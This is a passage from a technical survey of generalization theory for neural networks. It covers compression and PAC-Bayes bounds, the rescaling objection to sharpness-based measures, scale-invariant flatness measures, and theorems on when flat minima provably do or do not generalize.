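Flatness helps only indirectly, because the bound's penalty depends only on the length of the code. Rounding is harmless where the loss is flat, and a large low-loss region is easier to reach with a short vector u. The noise of small-batch training, often credited with finding flat minima, also made little difference. On MNIST the bound was 11.55% with small batches and 11.20% with full batches. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, it was 74.7% with small batches and 75.3% with full batches.

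Zhang and Louis question whether these bounds explain generalization in the original networks. They found that the compressed network's training error is large and grows with the size of the training set until it tracks the network's own test error, while the KL term stays almost constant. A similar pattern seems to hold on ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues' best compressed size there was 46.3 KB, which makes the bound's square-root term only about 0.32, so most of a bound above 90% must come from the compressed network's training error.

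Compression also gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained them with *SubLoRA*, which changes the weights through small low-rank matrices and generates those matrices from a shorter vector. Low-rank matrices alone gave a vacuous bound on how often the model's top guess for the next token (a word or part of a word) is wrong.

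That work treats each document as one example, which makes n small. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead. If documents average 1,000 tokens, n grows 1,000-fold and the square root in the bound shrinks by a factor of about 32 for the same compressed size. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof needs a concentration inequality for dependent data.

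### The best current figures

The tightest recent bounds for trained networks without added noise barely involve weight space. *Bound to Disagree* trains a second network, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. The original network's test error is at most the surrogate's bound plus the rate at which the two networks disagree, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. For a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the bound was 35.1% with a compressed surrogate, 28.1% with a noisy one, and 17.4% with one trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. A norm-based bound for the same ResNet-18 was about 10²¹ percent.

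Göring and colleagues also start from held-back data. They divide the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. Their bound on the network trained on all the data adds up three rates, each with an allowance for sampling error:

- how often a nearest-neighbour classifier, using the partly trained network's last hidden layer, mislabels the held-back part
- how often that classifier disagrees with the partly trained network there
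- how often the partly trained and fully trained networks disagree on unlabelled new images

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the bound was 12.4%. The nearest-neighbour step helps diagnose the network's features but does not tighten the bound. The partly trained network's error on the held-back part is at most the sum of the first two rates, so measuring that error directly would give a bound at least as tight.

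| Method | Data | Certified classifier | Its test error | Bound | Main source of tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to each weight, 2017 | Two-class MNIST | Noisy network | 3.4% | 16.1% | Flatness, with the prior at the initial weights |
| Compression, fixed prior, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | Compressed network | not listed | 58.2% | Compression |
| Compression, learned prior, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | Compressed network | not listed | 16.6% | Prior |
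| Noise, learned prior, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Noisy network | 11.3% | 14.0% | Prior |
| Surrogate tested on held-out data, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Trained ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Held-out data |
| Held-back parts, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Trained ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Held-out data |
| Held-back parts, 2026 | CIFAR-100 | Trained ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% | Held-out data |
| Frozen features, 2026 | ImageNet | Nearest-neighbour classifier | 20.9% | 23.1% | Pretraining and held-out data |

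The ImageNet figure uses features from DINOv2, a large image model pretrained on other data, and holds only if those features are independent of the images used for the bound. No model is trained on the target task, so this bound is a direct held-out test of the nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Compared with a plain test set

An ordinary test set gives much tighter bounds. Dziugaite and Roy bounded the test error at about 3% with held-out data and at 16–22% with PAC-Bayes. A network that mislabels 4.3% of 10,000 new photographs has a true error below 5% with 95% confidence. Göring and colleagues used the same number of new photographs, without their labels, to get a bound of 12.4%.

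Bounds computed from training data have the advantage that every labelled example can be used for training, though methods that split the training set give up some of it. Using every example matters most when labels are scarce, but a small n makes the complexity term large, so the bound is then likely to be vacuous.

A test-set guarantee also fails if someone keeps adjusting the network to the test set, while a PAC-Bayes bound still holds after any search over posteriors. But choosing from a fixed list of networks weakens the test-set guarantee only slightly. With 10,000 test examples, choosing the best of 1,000 networks raises the allowance for sampling error from about 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

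The better reason to want a bound is that it can explain a low test error by identifying a property of the network that forces it, whereas a test set only measures the error. The explanation covers only what happens after the prior is fixed, so Lotfi and colleagues prefer priors that do not depend on the data, even though these give looser bounds.

Zhang and Louis favour a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels. The bound stayed close to the test error on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and it ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty. This probability covers all the solutions together, like the volume in Maurer's bound for the Gibbs algorithm, so it does not measure whether a particular solution is flat or sharp.

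## The rescaling objection and measures that survive it

Test error depends only on the function a network computes, while sharpness also depends on the weights, and many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues based an objection on this in 2017, and many later definitions of sharpness are attempts to answer it.

### The argument

The objection concerns networks with ReLU units, and it has three premises.

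1. One can multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and divide all the weights in the next layer by α without changing the network's output on any input. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by α multiplies its output by α, and the next layer cancels the change.
2. Two networks with the same outputs have the same test error.
3. The same operation can raise sharpness above any limit.

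It follows that every network with low test error has a twin with the same test error and as much sharpness as one likes.

Nobody disputes the first two premises. For the third, Dinh and colleagues show how rescaling changes the Hessian. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the Hessian entries for pairs of weights in the first layer by α², multiplies those for pairs in the next layer by α², and leaves the mixed entries unchanged. At a minimum with a non-zero Hessian, at least one diagonal entry is positive. A very small or very large α, depending on the layer, makes that entry huge, and λ_max and the trace grow with it. In a deeper network, rescaling can make all the positive eigenvalues large at once, except for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer.

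Worst-case sharpness at radius ρ fails for a reason that is easier to see. Rescaling can shrink the first layer's norm below ρ and enlarge the next layer to compensate. The ball of radius ρ around the weights then contains a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. With ten equally common classes, the cross-entropy at that point is at least 2.3, however small ρ is.

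The volume of the low-loss region can't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones either, because Dinh and colleagues prove that it is infinite around every minimum of such a network. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for the version of sharpness that Keskar and colleagues measured in random subspaces.

### One weight per layer

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its weights are a and b, both positive, and it has a single training example with input 1 and target 1. With squared loss, the training loss is

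L = ½(ab − 1)²,

which is zero wherever ab = 1. At those points the second derivative is b² with respect to a, a² with respect to b, and 1 for the mixed term. The eigenvalues of this Hessian are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the loss does not change.

At a = b = 1, λ_max is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is about 100, although the network computes the same function. A step of length 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about 0.01 at the first point and about 0.5 at the second, where the step is enough to reduce b to zero and make the network's output zero.

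The volume argument is also easy to check here. The loss is below 0.02 wherever ab lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The part of this strip between a = 1 and a = 10 has an area of 0.4 × ln 10 ≈ 0.92. Each further tenfold range of a adds the same area, so the strip's total area is infinite.

### Sharpening without limit, flattening only so far

The example refutes the claim that low test error requires low raw sharpness. It also shows that raw sharpness alone cannot determine test error, since the same function can have any λ_max of 2 or more.

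Even if the rescaling objection holds, flat solutions could still generalize. Dinh and colleagues' theorems all use rescaling to make a flat minimum sharper, but there is a limit to how much rescaling can flatten a sharp one. Let T₁ and T₂ be the parts of the Hessian's trace that come from the two layers. After rescaling, the trace is T₁/α² + α²T₂, which is never less than 2√(T₁T₂). In the example, that limit is 2. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) describes the same landscape, in which the minima lie on a hyperbola and are flat near (1, 1) and sharp near the axes. For networks with one weight per layer and any depth, *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds a single flattest point in each connected valley of minima. So rescaling cannot always make a network that does badly on new data look flat.

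Three other operations do flatten without limit, and each weakens the claim in a different way.

- **Changing the variables.** If one writes each weight as a tenth of a new variable, the curvature in the new variables is 100 times lower. Dinh and colleagues conclude that sharpness means nothing until one has fixed a parametrization. But people do fix one when they train.
- **Scaling up every layer.** This preserves the predicted labels but not the scores. As the earlier PAC-Bayes example showed, it can flatten a network that has memorized random labels, so "low raw sharpness means low test error" is false for zero-one loss.
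- **Scaling weights that feed a normalization layer.** This preserves the scores too, and it needs its own repair.

### Does the PAC-Bayes bound escape?

The PAC-Bayes bound on the perturbed classifier holds for all posteriors at once, so it remains valid after any rescaling. Rescaling therefore cannot give a bad network a strong guarantee, but it does change the value of the bound and can make it too loose to be useful for a good network.

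In the example, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ raises the loss by ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴ on average, and the KL divergence from a prior centred at zero is (a² + b²)/(2σ²). If the average rise is limited to 0.01, then a = b = 1 allows σ = 0.1 and gives a KL divergence of 100. Rescaling to a = 10 and b = 0.1 allows only σ ≈ 0.014 and gives a KL divergence of about 250,000. With 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 100 adds about 0.03 to a bound, while one of 250,000 makes the bound vacuous. Rescaling worsens the bound by raising both the sharpness and the norm.

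Dinh and colleagues point out that the KL divergence does not depend on the parametrization. Rescaling the prior and the posterior together leaves it unchanged. It changes in the example because only the posterior moves.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove the dependence on rescaling by describing each network by the products of weights along its paths and the signs of its weights, which rescaling does not change. They prove that a McAllester-type bound holds with the KL divergence between the posterior and prior distributions of these descriptions. Merging networks that compute the same function cannot increase the KL divergence, so the new bound is never worse than the original.

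This KL divergence has no closed form in general, so Rouchouse and colleagues compute an upper limit on it, the smallest ordinary KL divergence over all rescalings of the hidden units. Searching for the best rescaling after training adds no penalty to the bound on test error. For fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the search typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

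### Scaling the noise to the weights

A more common repair changes the perturbation. Adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its size:

max L(w + v) − L(w), over all v with Σ(vᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

If rescaling multiplies wᵢ by t, it also multiplies the permitted moves of that weight by t, and each rescaled move has the same effect on the network. The measure is therefore exactly invariant, even if every hidden unit has its own factor. In the example it is about ½ρ² × 2 at every minimum. With zero-one loss, scaling up the whole network also leaves the measure unchanged, because it changes no predicted label.

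The proportionality has to be exact. Keskar and colleagues let each weight move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), and the added 1 makes their measure change under rescaling. In the example, the largest rise in loss over their box is about nine times as large at a = 10 as at a = 1, compared with about 25 times for a box with equal sides.

Adaptive SAM, a variant of SAM, minimizes the loss at the worst point in this region. To first order, the move to that point is vᵢ = ρwᵢ²gᵢ/√(Σwⱼ²gⱼ²), where g is the gradient. This move transforms correctly under rescaling, but the ordinary gradient step that then updates the weights does not. Two equivalent networks can therefore compute different functions after one update.

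A useful guarantee is hard to get from fully proportional noise. Suppose the noise on weight wᵢ has standard deviation c|wᵢ| and the prior, centred at zero, has the same widths. Each weight then contributes 1/(2c²) to the KL divergence, whatever its size, so the total is p/(2c²) for p weights. Rescaling leaves this total unchanged, but for a given c it depends only on the number of weights. With c = 0.5 and the 1.65 million weights of the small Inception network, it is 3.3 million, far too large for a useful bound with 50,000 examples. The prior is also invalid, as noted earlier, because it depends on the trained weights.

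A coarser version avoids both problems by giving each layer k its own noise level σₖ, so that the KL divergence is the sum of ‖Wₖ‖_F²/(2σₖ²) over the layers. Rescaling a layer and its noise together changes nothing. One can choose the levels after training from a preset list. With 100 candidates for each of ten layers, this adds only ln(100¹⁰) ≈ 46 to the KL divergence. The relevant quantity for each layer is then its squared norm times its share of the Hessian's trace. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, also use a PAC-Bayes analysis to define flatness independently of scale. They note that bounds built on matrix norms have the same scale problem as raw flatness.

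### Networks with normalization layers

If batch normalization follows a layer with weight matrix W, multiplying W by any c > 0 leaves the network's function unchanged. This divides the Hessian for those weights by c², so every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily flat in W. Dinh and colleagues make the same point about weight normalization, which writes a weight vector as a length times a direction.

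The repair is to multiply the curvature by the squared norm, or equivalently to divide W by its norm before measuring:

‖W‖² × λ_max.

The product ‖W‖²λ_max is 9,600 both for a layer with norm 20 and λ_max = 24 and for the same layer rescaled to norm 200, where λ_max = 0.24. In a PAC-Bayes bound, one can likewise rescale W to norm 1, which turns its norm term into 1/(2σ²). The averages that batch normalization stores for test time must then change with W, and the bound must include them as learned weights because they come from the training data.

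Ordinary training recipes can produce such differences in scale. Zhang and Louis prove that, for a scale-invariant network, training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) gives the same predictor at every step as a run with an exponentially growing learning rate. Any measure that is sensitive to the size of the weights can differ between the two runs by orders of magnitude.

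This repair handles only one symmetry. In the two-weight example, which has no normalization, ‖w‖²λ_max is 4 at one minimum and about 10,000 at the other.

### Curvature relative to the Fisher matrix

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* defines sharpness relative to the Fisher information matrix G as

S_R = tr(G⁻¹H).

At a minimum, a smooth change of the weights that preserves the function transforms G and H by the same factors, which cancel inside the trace. The lemma is correct wherever G has an inverse, and the paper assumes that G is positive definite. But in a ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry that the paper sets out to handle leaves G with no inverse, because moving along a rescaling direction changes no prediction and so gives G a zero eigenvalue.

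One can use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the zero eigenvalues. In the two-weight example, with the output read as the mean of a Gaussian of variance 1, S_R is then 1 at every minimum. But for squared loss at an interpolating solution, G and H are the same matrix, so S_R is just the number of non-zero eigenvalues. It would generally be the same for a network that has learned and one that has memorized random labels. With cross-entropy, G and H differ by a term that involves the prediction errors.

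The paper's PAC-Bayes bound has more faults than the two already described, the misused λ_max and the smallest eigenvalue of G. It reads

test loss − training loss ≤ √( [ (p²/σ₀²)/(S_R λ_min(G)) + ln(1/δ) ] / 2n ),

where σ₀ is the prior's standard deviation. The text says that the bound increases with S_R, but S_R is in the denominator, so the bound gets smaller as the minimum gets sharper. The proof also replaces x − 1 − ln x by x, where x is the ratio of the posterior's variance to the prior's. That is valid only if x is at least 1/e. At x = 0.01, the proof charges 0.005 per weight when the true charge is 1.8. Even a corrected proof would not give an invariant bound, because λ_min(G) and equal noise on all weights both change under rescaling.

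The experiments do little to distinguish S_R from the raw trace of the Hessian. In the MNIST runs, S_R is about 500 times the trace nearly every time, so the two measures rank the networks the same way. The paper attributes this to a nearly uniform Fisher matrix, but the estimator adds a damping constant to each Fisher entry, and a large constant would produce the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the raw trace correctly ranked the networks trained with the Adam optimizer and SGD, but S_R was lower for the Adam network (about 227,000 against 386,000), which had slightly worse accuracy (79.4% against 80.3%).

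### Relative flatness and its stand-in

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiply the curvature of one layer by the size of its weights. If w_s is the row of weights into unit s, and H_st is the block of the Hessian for rows s and t, relative flatness is

κ = Σ (w_s · w_t) × tr(H_st), summed over all pairs of rows.

For the last layer of a softmax classifier and a single example, κ is ‖h‖² times the variance of the class weight vectors under the predicted probabilities, where h is the vector of features entering the layer. Multiplying h by α and dividing the weights by α leaves κ unchanged, but rescaling the hidden units by different factors can change it. With two classes, κ is proportional to ‖h‖² times the squared length of the difference between the two weight vectors. If both h and that difference are (1, 1), the product is 4. Multiplying the first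 feature by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 gives (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which raises the product to about 102.

The bound for this measure treats the network as a feature extractor followed by a final model. Relative flatness limits how much the loss changes when the features of a training example shift slightly. The bound also assumes that the true label stays the same under such shifts and that the training examples represent the distribution well in feature space. These assumptions are demanding when there are hundreds of features. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) adapts the measure to convolutional networks.

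In practice, researchers often replace κ with an upper limit that is easier to compute,

‖W‖_F² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²),

where W holds the last layer's weights and p the predicted probabilities. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this proxy brings the original problem back. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, and so does κ. The proxy can grow without limit. Take two classes, one feature equal to 1, and weights 1 and −1. Both κ and the proxy are 0.42. Adding 10 to each weight leaves κ at 0.42 and raises the proxy to about 42.

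Subtracting the average row from W fixes this, and Opazo proves that the centred proxy is the smallest value among all equivalent versions. It is still loose, and was over 100 times κ on ten small transformers trained on modular addition.

The defect matters most when the proxy is a training objective. Opazo built 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, one with a proxy 100 times larger than the other's, and trained each network for one step. With the raw proxy in the objective, the predictions diverged in every pair. In the pairs of small networks trained on subtraction, 15% to 21% of predictions disagreed afterwards. With the centred version, the predictions in each pair still matched almost to machine precision. But Opazo chose the factor of 100 deliberately. In five ordinary ResNets, the raw proxy began only 10% to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay closed the gap.

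Opazo also finds an error in a guarantee from *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026). The guarantee uses the proxy to limit how much the loss on an example can rise when its input changes slightly. It leaves out the slope of the loss because the average slope is zero at a minimum, but the slopes for single examples need not be zero. With three examples at the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0, a small change in input raises the loss on one of them by 0.0023, while the formula's limit is 0.000011. Replacing the proxy with κ would not fix the guarantee, because for a small enough change the missing slope term is larger than any curvature term.

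### Removing the symmetry altogether

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all equivalent weights as one point and measures the trace of the Hessian on the resulting space, so the result is invariant by construction. In the two-weight example, the points are the values of u = ab, the loss is ½(u − 1)², and the curvature is 1.

It comes with a theorem for squared loss at interpolating solutions:

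expected squared error ≤ 2νε²(K × quotient flatness + L²) + 4M²δ.

Here all but a share δ of new inputs lie within distance ε of a training input, ν limits how unevenly they cluster, and K depends on the first layer's weights and the size of the inputs. L limits how fast the true function changes, and M limits the size of both functions. The network must also be exactly linear around each training input. Flatness limits how steep the learned function is there, and steepness matters little if new inputs are close to the training inputs.

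Miyagawa's test of the theorem drew new inputs from balls of radius 0.15 around 25 training points in four dimensions, so the covering condition held by design. For photographs, ε would be large. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy or directly bound zero-one loss. The trace is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how one measures distance on the new space. For example, if the target were 2, the curvature would be 1 in terms of u and 4 in terms of ln u.

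| Measure | a = b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 | Guarantee that comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_max | 2 | 100 | None by itself |
| KL divergence, one noise level for all weights | 100 | 250,000 | PAC-Bayes, valid but loose after rescaling |
| λ_max with moves scaled to each weight | 2 | 2 | None with a prior fixed in advance |
| Squared norm × trace, per layer | 1 | 1 | PAC-Bayes with preset noise levels |
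| ‖w‖²λ_max | 4 | 10,000 | PAC-Bayes, for normalized layers |
| Fisher sharpness, pseudo-inverse | 1 | 1 | Published proof fails |
| Relative flatness | 1 | 1 | Needs representative features and locally constant labels |
| Quotient flatness | 1 | 1 | Squared error only, new inputs close to training inputs |

### Can the geometry of weight space be a cause?

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that geometry which can be "manufactured from nothing" cannot cause anything, since reparametrization can inflate the Hessian a hundredfold without changing a prediction. It proposes that generalization is instead driven by "weakness", the volume of completions compatible with the learned function, which depends on what the network does and not on its weights.

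Rescaling a finished network shows that its raw sharpness does not cause its test error. But training takes place in particular coordinates, and curvature in those coordinates can still affect which function it reaches. With step size η, gradient descent can settle only where λ_max is at most 2/η. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so the minimum at a = 10 is unstable and the one at a = 1 is stable. If even the flattest version of a function exceeds the limit, no rescaling can make it stable, so the instability is a property of the function itself.

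The paper's other evidence is even weaker. On MNIST, the accuracy advantage of large-batch training shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 examples to 0.02% with 60,000, and the paper argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder. But nearly every influence on the generalization gap shrinks as the dataset grows. Across 100 MNIST networks, the rank correlation with generalization was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness. Taken at face value, the negative sign is what the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. Weakness also depends on a choice of "embodied language", so it may have the same dependence on encoding that the paper objects to.

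Defenders of flatness can also reply that training rarely produces the lopsided networks in Dinh and colleagues' construction. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it ends near a = 1.02 and b = 0.98, where λ_max is almost exactly 2. To reach a = 10 and b = 0.1, it would have to start with a² − b² near 100. With larger steps, gradient descent leaves minima that are too sharp and moves along the valley to a flatter one, as *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* illustrates. The rescaling argument therefore cannot settle whether raw sharpness predicts test error among normally trained networks, which has to be measured.

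Two different functions can also be equally flat, which is a harder problem for defenders of flatness. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs a two-layer ReLU model with one solution that memorizes the training set and another that generalizes. The trace of the Hessian is the same at both, but once the training set is large enough, the solution that generalizes has a lower weight norm. The paper also found that flatness was not necessary for grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later does well on new data. Training with SAM did make this switch happen much sooner.

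## When flatness provably does and does not guarantee low test error

A PAC-Bayes bound does not settle whether flatness alone guarantees low test error, because the bound also depends on a norm term. Rescaling arguments do not settle it either, because they show only that networks with low test error can look sharp. Theorists have answered the question for some small models, mostly two-layer ReLU networks, and the answer depends on the loss, the number of inputs and whether the hidden units have biases (constant offsets). Many of the theorems concern the worst test error among all networks with λ_max at most 2/η, where η is the step size of gradient descent.

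### Why gradient descent settles only where λ_max is at most 2/η

Close to a minimum w\*, the gradient of the training loss is about H(w − w\*). Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient at each step, so

w_new − w\* ≈ (I − ηH)(w_old − w\*).

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it, and the weights converge. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps the weights are 58 times as far away. The distance does not grow as long as the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means λ ≤ 2/η. This must hold in every direction, so λ_max ≤ 2/η.

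This argument uses a quadratic approximation of the loss, so it describes training only near a minimum. In experiments, λ_max often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers around that value, a pattern called the edge of stability. The theorems therefore cover every network with λ_max ≤ 2/η, whether or not it is at a minimum, and fewer networks meet this condition when the step size η is larger.

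### One input and squared loss

The clearest positive result is for regression with a single input. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with noisy labels and half the mean squared error as the loss. The network computes a piecewise linear function f, with a kink at each point where a hidden unit switches on or off. The total change of slope, ∫|f″(x)|dx, measures how wiggly the function is.

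Flatness limits this total. For squared loss, the Hessian has two parts:

H = average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ).

Take a hidden unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight c, which changes the slope by |ac| at its kink. On an example where the unit is active, the derivative with respect to a is proportional to c, and the derivative with respect to c is proportional to a. The sum of their squares is at least twice their product, so a kink adds curvature in proportion to |ac|, however one rescales the two weights. The amount also depends on how many examples lie beyond the kink. The second part of the Hessian vanishes if the network fits every label. Qiao and colleagues' main technical step is to bound it when the network does not, which gives

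∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + a term that depends on the label noise and the error of f.

If the inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the weight g(x) is about 0.14 in the middle and falls to zero at both ends.

Suppose 100 equally spaced inputs in [−1, 1] have labels that alternate between 1 and −1, and a network joins them with straight lines. Its slope changes by 198 at each of 98 kinks, and the weighted total of these changes is about 700. Since the network fits the labels exactly, λ_max must be at least about 1,400, and gradient descent can stay at this solution only if η is below 0.0015. Doubling the number of examples doubles the slopes and the number of kinks, so the minimum λ_max grows as n². Qiao and colleagues prove more generally that no network, however wide, can fit noisy labels at a stable minimum unless η is of order 1/n² or less.

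They then bound the squared distance between the network and the true function by about n^(−4/5), up to logarithms, at inputs strictly inside the range of the data. The bound therefore shrinks about 16-fold with 32 times as much data. The theorem requires that the training loss be no higher than the noise level, and that the total slope change of the true function also be limited. It applies to regression loss, not zero-one error. The restriction to the interior matters because g is close to zero at the ends of the range, and flatness barely limits the kinks there.

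### Many inputs and neural shattering

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to inputs drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, again with squared loss and λ_max ≤ 2/η. When d is large, most of these inputs lie near the surface of the ball. Flatness now limits a sum over hidden units, where each unit contributes its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector times a factor g. For a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre, g is about (1 − t)^(d+2). In ten dimensions, a unit with its boundary at t = 0.9 has a g of about 10⁻¹², so it can have enormous weights and still add very little to the sum.

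Flat networks still generalize in this setting, but the gap between training and test loss shrinks slowly as data is added. Liang and colleagues prove that with n training examples in d dimensions, the gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+4)), and that for some data distributions no method of estimating the test loss from the training set can guarantee an error smaller than order n^(−2/(d+1)). For d = 10, halving the upper bound takes 17 million times as much data, and halving the lower bound takes 45 times as much. Networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, have a gap of about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

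The proof of the lower bound uses a network whose units are each active only on a small cap near the surface of the ball. A high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many non-overlapping caps, so a flat network can treat many small groups of examples separately.

Training can produce such networks. In one experiment, a network with 2,048 hidden units was trained on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with noise of variance 1. At a step size of 0.9, λ_max hovered around 2/η, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly the noise variance. The paper calls this outcome "neural shattering". With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

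The result depends heavily on where the inputs lie. A follow-up, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026), considers inputs spread over several m-dimensional balls inside the d-dimensional space. The exponent then becomes −1/(2m+4), which depends on m rather than d. This is because the part of a unit's weights perpendicular to a ball has no effect on the inputs in it, so there are fewer ways to separate small groups of inputs from the rest.

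The rates get worse as the data moves towards the surface, and on the surface itself the guarantee disappears. For any distinct inputs on the sphere and any labels of size at most D, Liang and colleagues construct a network with at most n hidden units that fits every label and has

λ_max ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n.

For 100 examples with labels of ±1, λ_max is at most 1.03, compared with the 1,400 needed for alternating labels in one dimension. The construction gives each example its own unit, active on a cap that contains no other example. Each unit's curvature is small because it comes from only one term in an average over n examples.

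Their experiments support this. In 50 dimensions, a network trained on inputs from a sphere fitted the noise, with an error of about 1.02 against a noise variance of 1. A network trained in the same way on inputs from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Real images seem to lie between these extremes. When the same function generated the labels, gradient descent fitted the noise quickly on 30,000 random Gaussian inputs, but largely avoided fitting it for tens of thousands of steps on 30,000 MNIST images.

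### Hidden biases and the flattest networks

The condition λ_max ≤ 2/η may be a weak requirement, and the flattest networks might do better. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) tests this using the trace of the Hessian as the measure of sharpness. The inputs are strings of d numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers of ReLU units, and the loss is the mean squared error.

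If the hidden units have no biases, flatness guarantees low test error. When the number of training examples n is somewhat larger than d log d, every network that fits the training set with the smallest possible Hessian trace has a test loss of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The zero-one error has the same bound, because the squared error is at least 1 on any example where the network gets the sign wrong.

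For a network that fits every example exactly, the trace is twice the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖². A unit without a bias is active on either x or −x, so it is active on about half the inputs and adds to the trace on many examples. If the trace is small, the sum over units of incoming norm times outgoing weight must therefore also be small. Networks for which this sum is small cannot fit arbitrary labels, which gives the bound.

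Adding biases removes the guarantee. Every training input is a corner of a cube, so a plane can separate it from all the others. One can therefore build a network with one hidden unit per training example, active on that example and nowhere else on the cube. It fits the training set and outputs 0 for every unseen input. Its zero-one error is 1 − n/2^d, which for d = 30 and n = 100 is 99.99999%. (This counts an output of exactly 0 as a mistake. With random tie-breaking, the error would be about 50%, the same as guessing.)

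No network of this kind that fits the data has a smaller trace than the memorizing network. If x has length √d, then ‖∇f(x)‖² is at least 2√(d+1) for any such network that outputs 1 or −1 at x, by the same sum-of-squares inequality as before. The memorizing network reaches this limit on every training example, so its trace is 4√(d+1), or about 22 for d = 30. A second network, with four active units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers, also reaches the limit, and it labels every input correctly. Both networks are as flat as possible, so comparing their traces cannot identify the better one.

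Wen and colleagues trained networks with and without biases by applying SAM to one example at a time, which lowers the trace, with d = 30 and n = 100. Without biases, the network reached perfect test accuracy. With biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that solution performed much worse on new data. With a simplified layer normalization, which rescales the hidden outputs for each input, some of the flattest networks still memorize the training data, but SAM found one that generalized almost perfectly, so something other than the trace must have selected it. Wen and colleagues also extend their theorems to logistic loss with label smoothing, which trains towards probabilities slightly below 1 and so keeps the best outputs finite.

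### Flattest networks for multi-index data

*Flatness and Generalization* studies the same question for Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions of the input (a multi-index model). It covers two-layer networks without biases that fit all n = d examples, with squared error as the loss. The flatness measure is the trace after the most favourable rescaling. For ReLU units with incoming weights of length 1, this is about √d times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights.

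The first theorem concerns networks whose hidden units all point in directions nearly perpendicular to the ones that determine the labels. The labels are effectively random relative to these units' outputs, so fitting them takes large outgoing weights. This makes the trace at least about √n times its smallest possible value, or 100 times for 10,000 examples, and no rescaling can reduce it below that. These networks have high test error, and the theorem shows that they cannot be among the flattest.

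The second theorem bounds the test loss of networks whose outgoing weights are spread evenly, each of order 1/m for m hidden units. It applies only when the labels have very little noise. With n = 10,000 examples, m = 20,000 units and a bound that shrinks as n^(−0.1), the noise must be of order 0.00003, for labels of order 1.

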